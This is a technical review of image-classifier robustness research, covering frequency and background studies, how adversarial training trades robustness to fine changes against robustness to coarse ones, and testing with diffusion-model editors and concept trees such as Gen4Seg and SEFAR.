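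Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the averaging method. The adversarially trained network has higher mean accuracy than the ordinary network but does worse on mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors on each filter by the ordinary network's errors before averaging. On brightened pictures, the ordinary network was wrong 5% of the time and the adversarially trained one 13%, so that filter adds a ratio of about 2.6 to the average.

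One experiment shows the limits of the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural pictures are concentrated in the low ones. I think the alignment of the waves also matters, because shifting them against one another turns a smooth bank of fog into unrelated blotches without changing the strength of any frequency.

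The maps may not carry over to other networks either. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input pixels. They found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

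Frequency is an awkward scale of granularity for a tester interested in objects. Every wave fills the frame whatever the image shows, so adding one is a context-insensitive change. The frequency scale also doesn't match the region scale, because a change to a single pixel, the finest possible by region, contains every frequency in equal strength rather than only high ones.

### Region of the image

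The most intuitive scale is the part of the picture that changes: one pixel, a patch, an object, the background or the whole frame. But the steps on this scale have no fixed size. With the stereo camera described earlier, whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at 10 metres and 17 pixels at 100 metres, so recolouring the distant pedestrian's whole body may change fewer pixels than putting a sticker on the near one's coat.

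Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed the background and the foreground separately. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the main object from each and pasted it onto other backgrounds. The new backgrounds came from pictures of the same class in one test set and from pictures of a random class in another.

Of the ImageNet-trained classifiers tested, the most accurate labelled 96.8% of the original pictures correctly, 85.4% with a background from the same class and 77.6% with a random one. The 7.8-point gap between the last two figures is the fair measure of reliance on the background, because both of those sets involve cutting and pasting. Pasting, along with the switch to a less familiar scene, lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Comparing random backgrounds directly with the originals would have overstated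 reliance on the background as 19.2 points.

This gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for ImageNet-trained classifiers and from 13 to 22 points for classifiers trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Neither the number of classes nor the amount of training data seemed to account for it.

A search for the worst background for each object found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. That is a worst-case figure, and with random backgrounds the networks in the study were still right 54% to 78% of the time. A few backgrounds caused many of these errors. One, taken from an insect picture, made the classifier label 52% of the other objects as insects.

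Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on pictures with the object removed also reached 40% to 50% accuracy from the background alone, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds made networks rely less on the background. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy somewhat on the original pictures.

Backgrounds vary in how badly they mismatch an object, and choosing them at random hides this variation. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on 1,137 backgrounds, graded by the distance between the new object's class and the class of the object originally there. They measured distance using the weight vector for each class in a classifier's last layer. Two classes are close if their vectors point in similar directions. They averaged the distances over ten classifiers.

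Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, including CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. The drop between the closest and the furthest pairs ranged from 9 to 19 points. With the object painted out, six representative models still predicted its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

The steady decline in accuracy with distance depends on how distance is measured. Bersch and colleagues reproduced it with features from networks trained without labels, but not with distances taken from text or from WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words by meaning. The decline is also an average over backgrounds. Accuracy rose with distance on some of them, more often human surroundings than natural ones.

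A network may still detect an object when an unsuitable background leads it to the wrong answer. In one model that divides the image into small patches, many patches pointed to the right class in some of the misclassified images. Using these patches to re-rank the answers recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, but Bersch and colleagues measured the gain on the same images they had used to study the problem.

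Confining a change to the intended region is difficult. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, point out that tools for recolouring an object often alter details around it. To reduce this, they give the editing program an outline of the object. Without the outline, a failure that seems to be caused by the object's new colour could instead come from changes to the background.

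### Level of description

A tester can also set granularity through the wording of the requested change. "Change the vehicle in front" allows a van to become a bus, "change its colour" allows only the van's colour to change, and "make it teal" allows only the shade of teal to vary. Mozumder and colleagues arrange such descriptions in trees, with broad features at the top and specific values below.

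The level of description affects how visible a fault is in the results. Suppose the vehicle in front can be a truck, a bus or a saloon car, each in ten colours, and a network fails only on teal buses. A tester who tries all 30 combinations finds a failure rate of 3%. The rate is 10% among buses, 33% among teal vehicles and 100% among teal buses. The same fault produces all four rates, so a low rate at a broad level is weak evidence that there are no faults at narrower levels.

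A narrower description can change more of the picture than a broader one. Painting a bus teal alters half the pixels if the bus fills half the frame, whereas swapping a distant truck for a distant car might alter only two hundred pixels. The scale also depends on vocabulary, since the single word "foggy" describes a change to the entire scene, while a small change to the curve of a bumper may take a paragraph.

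Text inputs have their own scale, and Tamponi and colleagues mention tests that alter characters, words or whole sentences.

### Granularity and severity

Severity is the strength of a given kind of change. Turning one pixel from black to white is fine-grained and severe, while brightening the whole frame by 1% is coarse and mild.

Fog on CIFAR-10 images varies in severity but not in granularity, because it covers the whole frame at every level. In the Fourier study by Yin and colleagues, the ordinary network's accuracy at the five levels of fog was 96.1%, 94.8%, 94.0%, 90.7% and 74.3%. Accuracy fell by about 5 points over the first three steps combined and by 16 over the last, so the steps are not equal, and "severity 5" is only a label for one setting of one filter.

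Similarly, the background study by Bersch and colleagues always takes the background as the region and uses the distance between object and background as the severity.

Severity and granularity can be hard to separate in practice. A weak blur removes only the finest texture, but a strong one also removes the outlines of small objects. Increasing the severity therefore makes the change coarser in spatial frequency, although the blur still covers the whole frame.

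### Comparing magnitudes

For the two classifiers without adversarial training, the average magnitudes at which the search by Dunn and colleagues (2020) caused the chosen error were:

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Equal magnitudes at different layers produce different amounts of visible change, so ResNet50 is not necessarily about 21 times as robust to coarse changes as to medium ones, even though 89/4.2 ≈ 21.

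One difference between the layers is their number of activations. In the face generator, the 4×4 grid has 512 channels and therefore 8,192 activations, while the 512×512 grid has 32 channels and about 8.4 million activations. A perturbation of magnitude 4, spread evenly, moves each activation by 0.044 standard deviations in the 4×4 grid and by 0.0014 in the 512×512 grid, a ratio of 32.

Later layers then amplify or suppress the change. Bau and colleagues set the same 20 "door" units to the same values at different places in generated pictures of churches. A door appeared when the place was on a wall, in a size and style that suited the building, but nothing visible happened in the sky. The effect typically grew through the network until layer 12, and it ended up larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

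In the EfficientNet row, the smallest successful change found averages 36 when the search covers all 18 layers and 22 when it covers only the middle six. For the same pictures, the true minimum over all 18 can't be larger, because that search could have changed the middle six alone. The sets of pictures differ slightly, but the search more likely missed smaller changes when it had more layers to work with.

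Comparisons within a column are much safer, and Dunn and colleagues tell readers to make only those. They used the same starting pictures and target labels for every classifier, so a picture that is unusually easy to alter affects all of them. EfficientNet and ResNet50 were nearly equal in the first six layers, but in the last six EfficientNet withstood changes about three times as large. This is good evidence that EfficientNet is more robust to fine changes made by this generator, but not that it is three times as robust, because visible change does not necessarily grow in proportion to magnitude.

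A common unit would allow comparisons across columns. One could match changes by SSIM, the similarity score that Kar and colleagues used to pair flat filters with depth-aware ones, but it compares two pictures position by position, so a van that has moved half a metre counts as a large change even if a person would hardly notice. Human ratings would avoid that problem, but people would have to rate every kind of change. Until someone collects such ratings, it makes sense to compare models at one granularity at a time.

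## How adversarial training changes robustness at each granularity

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in pixel values. Dunn and colleagues found in 2020 that whether this benefit extends to larger changes depends on their granularity. Two pixel-robust classifiers withstood far larger changes to texture than an ordinary classifier of the same design. But when the changes affected whole objects, for example by adding an outcrop in front of a volcano, the pixel-robust classifiers failed at about a third of the magnitude at which the ordinary one failed.

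### Four classifiers on ImageNet

Two of the four classifiers in the experiment, a standard ResNet50 and an EfficientNet-B4, had no adversarial training. The EfficientNet-B4 used Noisy Student training, in which one network labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second network learns from those labels with noise added during training.

The other two were adversarially trained ResNet50s. One was trained against projected gradient descent within an L2 bound. (The paper gives this bound as 0.3, which may be a misprint for 3.0, since bounds of about 3 are usual on ImageNet.) The other was trained against a faster, single-step attack within an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Under attacks of the kind used in their training, they correctly classified 35% and 30% of ImageNet photographs, respectively.

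The table adds these two networks to Dunn and colleagues' average magnitudes for each group of BigGAN's layers. As before, a higher number suggests a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on photographs | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 76% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85% | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50, L2-trained | 58% | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
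| ResNet50, L-infinity-trained | 55% | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

After the human judges rejected unsuitable pictures, each test of the ordinary ResNet50 had 147 or 148 left, and each test of EfficientNet had 148 to 161. Tests of the L2-trained network had 133 to 138, and tests of the L-infinity-trained network had 95 to 123.

The fairest comparison is between the three ResNet50s, because they share a design. In the last six layers, the average change that fooled the L2-trained network was 19 times as large as the one that fooled the ordinary network (141/7.4), and the average for the L-infinity-trained network was 14 times as large. In the middle six layers, both ratios were about 5. In the first six, the ratio was 0.37 for the L2-trained network and 0.33 for the L-infinity-trained network.

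Together, the ratios show that adversarial training made networks more robust to fine changes and less robust to coarse ones, although a ratio of 0.33 does not mean that a network is a third as robust. The gain is easy to explain if, as Dunn and colleagues suggest, many changes to the generator's last layers fall inside or near the bound on pixel changes used in training. The loss is surprising because coarse changes fall far outside that bound, so one would expect adversarial training to have no effect on robustness to them.

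The paper states that the pixel-robust classifiers required "lower average magnitudes" in the last six layers, but "lower" should be "higher". The table shows higher magnitudes, and the argument in the same sentence only works if they are higher.

When the search could use all 18 layers, it needed changes more than eight times as large to cause errors in the pixel-robust ResNet50s as in the ordinary one. A developer who cares only about the smallest change of any kind that causes an error would therefore still prefer the pixel-robust networks. But this search still caused each of the four classifiers to get over 80% of the pictures wrong, even with fairly small changes.

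EfficientNet matched the pixel-robust networks in the middle six layers and over all 18 without losing any robustness in the first six. It differed from them in design, training data and training method, so the table cannot show which of these helped. But the result does suggest that a classifier can gain robustness to medium-sized changes without becoming fragile to coarse ones.

### Handwritten digits

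Dunn and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digits. They compared an ordinary network, which classified over 99% of the digits correctly, with an adversarially trained one, which classified 98% correctly normally and 95% when attacked. The generator was much smaller this time, so they split it into its first four and last four layers.

As on ImageNet, changes to the last four layers had to be larger to fool the adversarially trained network. The two networks had almost identical curves for the first four layers, so adversarial training neither improved nor harmed robustness to coarse changes.

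The paper attributes the difference from ImageNet to the simplicity of digits. An ImageNet picture at the generator's resolution contains about a thousand times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit. A digit also has no sky, background or foreground to vary, so the coarsest and finest changes are much more alike than in ImageNet pictures.

The adversarial training may also have been too mild to do harm. Its reported bound is 0.3 in the L2 norm, which allows a single pixel to change by 0.3 of the brightness range if no others change. An L-infinity bound of 0.3, the usual choice for this dataset, allows all 784 pixels to change by that much at once, giving an L2 norm of 8.4. Training several networks with increasingly loose bounds would show whether harm appears.

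### The proposed explanation

Dunn and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the ImageNet result, which has three premises:

1. Ordinary classifiers depend mainly on fine features such as texture.
2. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore fine features, so it depends on coarse ones instead.
3. Some of those coarse features are spurious.

If all three hold, a coarse change that breaks a spurious pattern should reduce a pixel-robust classifier's accuracy more than an ordinary one's. For example, an ordinary classifier might recognise castles by the texture of their stone, while a pixel-robust one relies partly on cloudy skies. Clearing the sky would then not affect the ordinary classifier but may fool the pixel-robust one.

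The argument depends heavily on the third premise. A classifier that recognised volcanoes by their cones would also depend on a coarse feature, but a darker sky would not cause it to misclassify them.

The paper cites three earlier studies as support, some more relevant than others. The most relevant are the frequency experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog, a mostly coarse change. Kang and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training gave little robustness to kinds of corruption absent from training, which is a lack of benefit rather than a harm. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that pixel-robust classifiers more often keep their old answer when a change has altered the correct one. This weakness is the opposite of the error in the volcano example, where the classifier changed its answer when it should not have.

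### Texture or local shape

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People tend to answer "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tend to answer "elephant". *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) mentions earlier findings that also suggest networks rely on texture. Some networks still performed well after researchers disrupted a picture's overall layout, and others did poorly on sketches, which keep shape but lack texture.

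A forced choice between shape and texture doesn't measure how much a network relied on each. If a network sees a cat's shape with an elephant's texture and gives "elephant" a score of 5.1 and "cat" a score of 5.0, the test records a preference for texture, although the network relied on shape almost as much. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) therefore separates how much information about shape a network contains from how much that information contributes to its answers.

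In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoid the conflict by suppressing shape, texture or colour in a picture and measuring how much performance drops. They conclude that convolutional networks such as ResNet50 rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and that modern designs and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images depend more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

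This contradicts the first premise as worded, but perhaps not the whole explanation. The curve of an ear is local, and a generator's later layers could well alter it along with the fur. If the premise referred to "small-scale features" instead of "texture", the rest of the argument could stay much the same.

Another finding fits the proposed explanation less well. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* reports that architectures that are more accurate on ImageNet generally have less texture bias. EfficientNet-B4 is more accurate than ResNet50, so it probably relies less on texture and more on coarser features. If the explanation is right, it should also be more fragile to coarse changes, yet it was the most robust of the four classifiers in the first six layers. Its coarse features may be better, but then the amount a classifier relies on coarse features explains little by itself.

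One reason to accept the second premise is that a network that ignores fine detail and still classifies 58% of photographs correctly must be using something coarser. The next study examines whether that is the object or its surroundings.

### Core and spurious features in a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, start with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It predicts a number y from a list of features x. Some features are core, meaning that they determine y up to random noise w. The rest are spurious: they correlate with the core features but add no information once those are known. In symbols,

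y = ⟨x, θ*⟩ + w

where ⟨x, θ*⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by their true weights θ*, and the true weight of every spurious feature is zero.

A predictor with weights θ answers ⟨x, θ⟩. Adversarial training picks θ to minimise the average squared error after the worst change δ within a bound ε. For a linear predictor, the worst change has a simple effect:

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (y − ⟨x + δ, θ⟩)² = (|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)², with 1/p + 1/q = 1

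The attack adds ε times the size of the weights to the original error, and the measure of size depends on the attack's bound. For an L1 bound, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input, it is the largest absolute weight. For an L2 bound it is the L2 norm of the weights, and for an L-infinity bound it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a core feature records the outline of a boat and a spurious one records blue water, and the two always have equal values in training. A predictor can use the boat alone, with weights (1, 0), or share the work equally, with weights (½, ½). Both make perfect predictions on unaltered training data, but the worst attack does not add the same error to both:

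| Weights on boat and water | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε | ε |
| (½, ½) | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |

Under an L1 or L2 bound, relying on both features improves robustness because the attacker has to divide a limited perturbation between them. Adversarial training therefore favours the predictor that uses the water as well as the boat's outline. If the boat is on a trailer in a car park, its outline still has the value 1 but the water has the value 0. The predictor that uses only the outline still outputs 1, while the one that uses both features outputs 0.5.

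Under an L-infinity bound, splitting the weight between the boat and water features doesn't improve robustness, because the attacker can change both by ε at once. This holds only when the features have the same scale. If the water feature is three times as large as the boat feature, a weight of ⅓ on the water feature alone gives perfect predictions in training, and the attack can shift the output by only ε/3.

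Real correlations are imperfect, so adversarial training has to weigh this protection against lost accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues show that for features and noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the average loss is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where σ is the typical error on unaltered data, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. When ε is zero, this reduces to σ² and the true weights are best. As ε grows, the size of the weights matters more, and it can pay to accept a larger σ in return for smaller weights spread over more features.

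They then computed the best weights for an example with two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 bounds, the share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with ε. Under an L-infinity bound, it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. They also broke the correlations at test time by adding random noise to the spurious features. This consistently degraded a predictor trained on all five features more than one restricted to the two core features.

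### Twenty adversarially trained networks

To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks. The adversarially trained networks used the same two designs, each trained with either L2 or L-infinity bounds, at five sizes for each type of bound.

One test used the cut-and-paste images by Xiao and colleagues to measure how much accuracy dropped when a random background replaced one from the same class. Accuracy dropped more than the ordinary network's for nine of the ten L2-trained networks, but for only five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones. The relative drop was 18.9% for ResNet50 trained with an L2 bound of 5, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

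Waterbirds, another artificial dataset, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird's habitat. The researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on these pictures, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L-infinity-trained ones.

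They also added noise to different parts of real photographs and compared the damage. As the L2 bound in training grew, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise elsewhere. With L-infinity training, this happened on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on a dataset with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are 1,000 classes to tell apart, which would agree with their linear model. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not measure the scale.

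ObjectNet provides a test without pasted backgrounds. It consists of photos people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. On the Common Corruptions filters, which distort object and background alike, the corresponding ratio was about the same for all networks.

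Dividing by ImageNet accuracy is a rough correction because weak classifiers of any kind might lose proportionately more accuracy on a hard test. Ordinary networks with equally low ImageNet accuracy would have made a better comparison. ObjectNet changes viewpoints as well as backgrounds, so its results isolate the effect of spurious features less cleanly than tests with pasted backgrounds do.

A final experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures tinted so that five classes were usually slightly red and the other five slightly green. The trained networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was a more reliable sign of the class, provided the test pictures followed the same pattern. A spurious feature can thus protect a classifier against an attacker, as the linear model predicts.

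Together, these experiments support the idea that adversarial training with an L2 bound makes classifiers depend more on backgrounds, and unlike the BigGAN experiment, they use real photographs of objects. The evidence that L-infinity training has this effect is much weaker. In the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, however, the L-infinity-trained network was slightly more fragile to coarse changes than the L2-trained one (29 against 33). Two networks with different training procedures are too few to refute the theory, but they don't show the difference between norms that it predicts.

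### Other explanations for the ImageNet result

The pixel-robust networks in the BigGAN experiment were also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 55% to 58% compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet50. A less accurate network may have narrower margins on the images it classifies correctly, which would make those classifications easier to change.

A rough calculation suggests that lower accuracy explains only part of the drop in magnitude. From ResNet50 to EfficientNet, accuracy rises by 9 points and the magnitude in the first six layers rises by 8. If accuracy alone had that effect, a loss of 18 to 21 points would lower the magnitude from 89 to a little over 70, well above the observed 29 and 33. This is weak evidence, though, because it extrapolates from only two networks, which also differ in design. A better test would be to train an ordinary ResNet50 and stop when it reaches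 57% accuracy.

Each classifier was also tested only on pictures that it had labelled correctly before any change, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The less accurate classifiers kept an easier set of pictures, which should make them look more robust. But more of their correct answers may have had small margins, which would make them look less robust. It would have helped to restrict the analysis to pictures that all four classifiers labelled correctly and to report each classifier's margins on the unchanged pictures.

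The human judgments add some noise. The L-infinity-trained network's starting pictures were nearly the same whichever layers the search would alter, so the judges should have rejected about the same number each time. They rejected 69 of 164 in the test of the first six layers, but 43 of 166 in the tests of the middle and last six. Stricter judges would also tend to reject more of the altered pictures. Rejected changes do not count as successful attacks, so stricter judging should have made the network look more robust to coarse changes and cannot easily explain the reversal.

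The samples are small, so a few pictures with very large magnitudes could pull an average up to 89, and the table of magnitudes has no margins of error. Such outliers are an unlikely cause, though, because Dunn and colleagues also plotted the share of pictures fooled at each magnitude, in batches of 30, and those curves show the same pattern in the first six layers.

The search method is harder to rule out, because a gradient search can miss smaller changes that would also work. Moayeri and colleagues mention earlier work showing that adversarial training makes gradients line up better with what people see. Such gradients might lead the search more directly to a coarse change that works, in which case part of the ordinary network's apparent robustness would come from the search missing smaller changes. Repeating each search from several starting points, with a more slowly relaxed limit, would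 test this.

BigGAN generated every picture in the experiment. A pixel-robust network might respond differently from an ordinary one to the generator's small imperfections, and the experiment does not show how either network would respond to the same coarse change in a photograph.

### When adversarial training helps

Adversarial training can help with fine-grained changes that occur in real use, as Yin and colleagues found for noise and blur. Moayeri and colleagues also cite research in which features from adversarially trained networks worked better on new tasks than ordinary features did, although those networks were less accurate on the original task.

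*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) claims in its title that adversarial training helps under natural shift. Sound recordings differ greatly from photographs of volcanoes, but the result is evidence against any general rule that adversarial training harms performance in new conditions.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) give the most direct theoretical reply to the linear model in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They study a two-class classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and how easily each feature separates the classes. To keep the mathematics manageable, they replace adversarial training with two steps. They first train a classifier on clean data, then use it to perturb the data and train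 a second classifier on the result.

In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time. When the bias in the training data was moderate, adversarial training with L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy on this test data over a wide range of conditions. When the bias was severe, it helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier, training with either L2 or L-infinity perturbations could reduce accuracy.

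Experiments with standard adversarial training showed a similar pattern, but only with linear classifiers on artificial data. The perturbations in the theoretical results were also tiny, with ε = 0.01 for features whose class means were between 0.5 and 3 from zero. Moayeri and colleagues found that harm grows with ε, so the two papers may largely describe different ranges of ε. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separability of features in real images is hard to measure, and without that measurement a developer cannot tell which case applies.

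The bias is severe in the earlier example, where 99% of stationary buses stood at marked stops. The markings may also be easier for a classifier to detect than a stationary bus seen from every angle, in which case adversarial training is most likely to do harm.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The background experiments support part of the explanation for the reversal, but nobody appears to have replicated it directly by comparing ordinary and pixel-robust classifiers on coarse and fine changes from a generator. As of October 2026, the ImageNet result still seems to depend on two pixel-robust networks and one generator.

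Recent studies of larger vision models mostly address other questions. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of CLIP and DINOv2 on nine common edits, such as compression, brightness and blur, and found the models generally not robust. Frosted-glass blur, for example, cut one classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. The study provides no evidence for or against the reversal, because the models had no adversarial training and the edits were fixed filters.

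*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests 36 image classifiers against six kinds of attack, including colour changes, blocked-out regions and artistic styles. Robustness improved only logarithmically with the amount of training data, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

The closest test to the original is in face recognition. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) change real photographs of faces through the latent space of the StyleGAN3 generator. Their search method, BoundStyle, looks for a small change that stops a recognition network from matching two pictures of the same person. The most common changes involve age, lighting, pose and face width, so they are mostly coarse.

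The researchers trained one ResNet on such edits and another on the same edits plus small pixel changes. On 216 pairs of faces, the networks recognised these percentages correctly under attack:

| Size of the latent change | Edits only | Edits and pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 1.5 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |

The differences amount to one to three pairs of faces, so adding pixel changes had no clear effect on coarse robustness. But it helped by up to 9 points against another attack, DiffPrivate, which seems to mix visible edits with faint pixel noise.

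This looks more like the MNIST result than the ImageNet one, but the experiment's design could have hidden harm from the pixel training. Shapira and colleagues trained both networks on the coarse edits themselves, which may have repaired any damage. The proper comparison would be a network trained only on pixel changes, which they did not include.

The substitute is DOA, a form of adversarial training that places misleading patches on faces. Compared with no defence, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points against the largest BoundStyle changes and had mixed effects against smaller ones. The drop is consistent with the reversal, but a patch can change a small region drastically, which is quite different from changing every pixel slightly.

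Results for the largest edits are also the least reliable. When 181 people judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same person, they correctly matched about 85% of unaltered same-person pairs but only 33% of pairs with the largest edits. A network that no longer matches such a pair may be making the same judgment as most people. At a latent change of 1, people still matched 65% of pairs, and DOA's effect ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3.

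Training on the coarse edits themselves had a much clearer benefit. At a latent change of 2, the full method raised ResNet's accuracy from 70.8% to 84.3% on one set of faces and from 59.6% to 65.4% on another. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 99.5% and 100% on the two sets. However, preparing the training pictures took about nine days on one GPU, and training each network took four days on eight GPUs.

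## Editing scenes with diffusion models and concept hierarchies

A tester using a diffusion model can choose the change in advance by typing an instruction such as "make the van green", whereas the search through a generator's activations changes several features at once, and she does not choose which.

### How an instruction edits a photograph

A diffusion model learns from pictures that a program has gradually buried in noise. Each step computes

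zₜ = √α · zₜ₋₁ + √(1 − α) · ε

where z₀ is the picture, ε is fresh random noise and α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99 throughout, the picture keeps a weight of 61% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 1,000. The model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes what it predicts, while a text description steers each prediction.

Yin and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the frequency maps) built an editing program called Gen4Seg on such a model. To change the colour of a horse in a photograph, it does the following:

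1. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together, describes the photograph: "a photo of a white horse on the grass". A language model then changes "white" to "brown".
2. The program works out, approximately, the noise from which the diffusion model would rebuild the photograph.
3. The diffusion model removes this noise twice in parallel, once with each description. The program copies some activations from the first run into the second to preserve the layout.
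4. After each step, the program replaces everything outside a mask of the horse with the values from the first run.

If M is 1 on the horse and 0 elsewhere, the last step is

z* ← M ⊙ z* + (1 − M) ⊙ z

where z* belongs to the run with the new description and z to the run with the old one. With M = (0, 1, 1, 0), z* = (5, 6, 7, 8) and z = (1, 2, 3, 4), the result is (1, 6, 7, 4).

The mask is necessary because the diffusion model matches words to parts of the picture only roughly. Gen4Seg therefore also shifts the model's attention for the edited word into the masked area, and uses an add-on network to keep the picture consistent with the outlines of its objects. In tests on colour, material and texture edits, step 4 alone cut a measure of unwanted structural change from 0.052 to 0.010, and all three safeguards together cut it to 0.005.

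To move an object, Gen4Seg cuts it out, pastes it elsewhere and repaints only the gap. If a van 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, the gap is a strip at most 20 pixels wide, so the model generates little new content.

Unlike perturbing activations, this kind of editing can start from a real photograph, lets the tester name the change before the test begins, and doesn't require the gradients of the network under test.

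Testing with a diffusion editor means giving up the search for the smallest harmful change. The editor generates several versions of a green van, for example, and the tester counts how many cause errors. This resembles an average-case test, except that the average depends on which images the editor tends to produce. If it nearly always produces a saloon car when asked for a different vehicle, the failure rate provides very little evidence about how the network handles trucks.

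### Robustness relative to a requirement

SEFAR, the program by Mozumder and colleagues, tests a network against written requirements. Each requirement has a precondition about the scene and a postcondition about the output. In the main driving example, the car must not accelerate when a vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

Let P(x) mean that the precondition holds in picture x, and Q(N(x)) that the output of network N meets the postcondition. Let Δ(x, f) be the picture after an edit to feature f. The network is robust if, for every picture x and every feature f that is irrelevant to the precondition,

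[P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))] ⇒ [P(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ Q(N(Δ(x, f)))]

A network that meets the requirement on the original picture must also meet it on the edited one. If the edit accidentally removes the vehicle, P no longer holds and the car may accelerate without failing the test.

This definition is more lenient than requiring the same output before and after the edit. A car that brakes gently behind a white van and harder behind a green one still satisfies the definition. The leniency makes sense because the network outputs acceleration and steering as continuous numbers, which almost any edit will change slightly.

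A person has to decide which features are irrelevant. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. The rule would no longer apply if the bus were changed into a saloon car, so vehicle type is relevant to that rule.

### The concept tree and the loop

The tester lists the irrelevant features in trees that run from coarse to fine. Part of the driving tree looks like this:

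- VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
- Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
- Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

"Or" allows any combination of the branches and "xor" allows at most one. The underscore leaves room for features that nobody thought to list.

SEFAR then works down the tree:

1. It takes 100 pictures on which the network meets the requirement, and has an image editor change one feature ten times in each, which gives 1,000 tests.
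2. It runs the network on the edited pictures and keeps the failures.
3. It shows a vision-language model each failing picture beside its original and asks which of the listed sub-features changed, and what else did.
4. It groups answers with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and picks the most common groups.
5. It repeats the test with these narrower features and drops or postpones those that caused few failures.

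Step 3 examines only the failures, so it can't separate what causes errors from what the editor draws most often. An editor that paints most vehicles blue will produce many blue failures even if the colour makes no difference. The repeat in step 5 corrects for this by measuring the failure rate for blue vehicles. In the driving example, the blue group covered 69% of the image pairs, but green had a much higher failure rate.

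### From the vehicle in front to a green one

In the first round, the editor replaced the vehicle in front. The failing pictures suggested that the vehicle's colour and type mattered, so the second round changed one of these at a time. Further questions to the vision-language model narrowed the colours to blue, green and teal. The model's answers introduced teal, which was not in the tester's tree.

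| Change to the vehicle in front | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |

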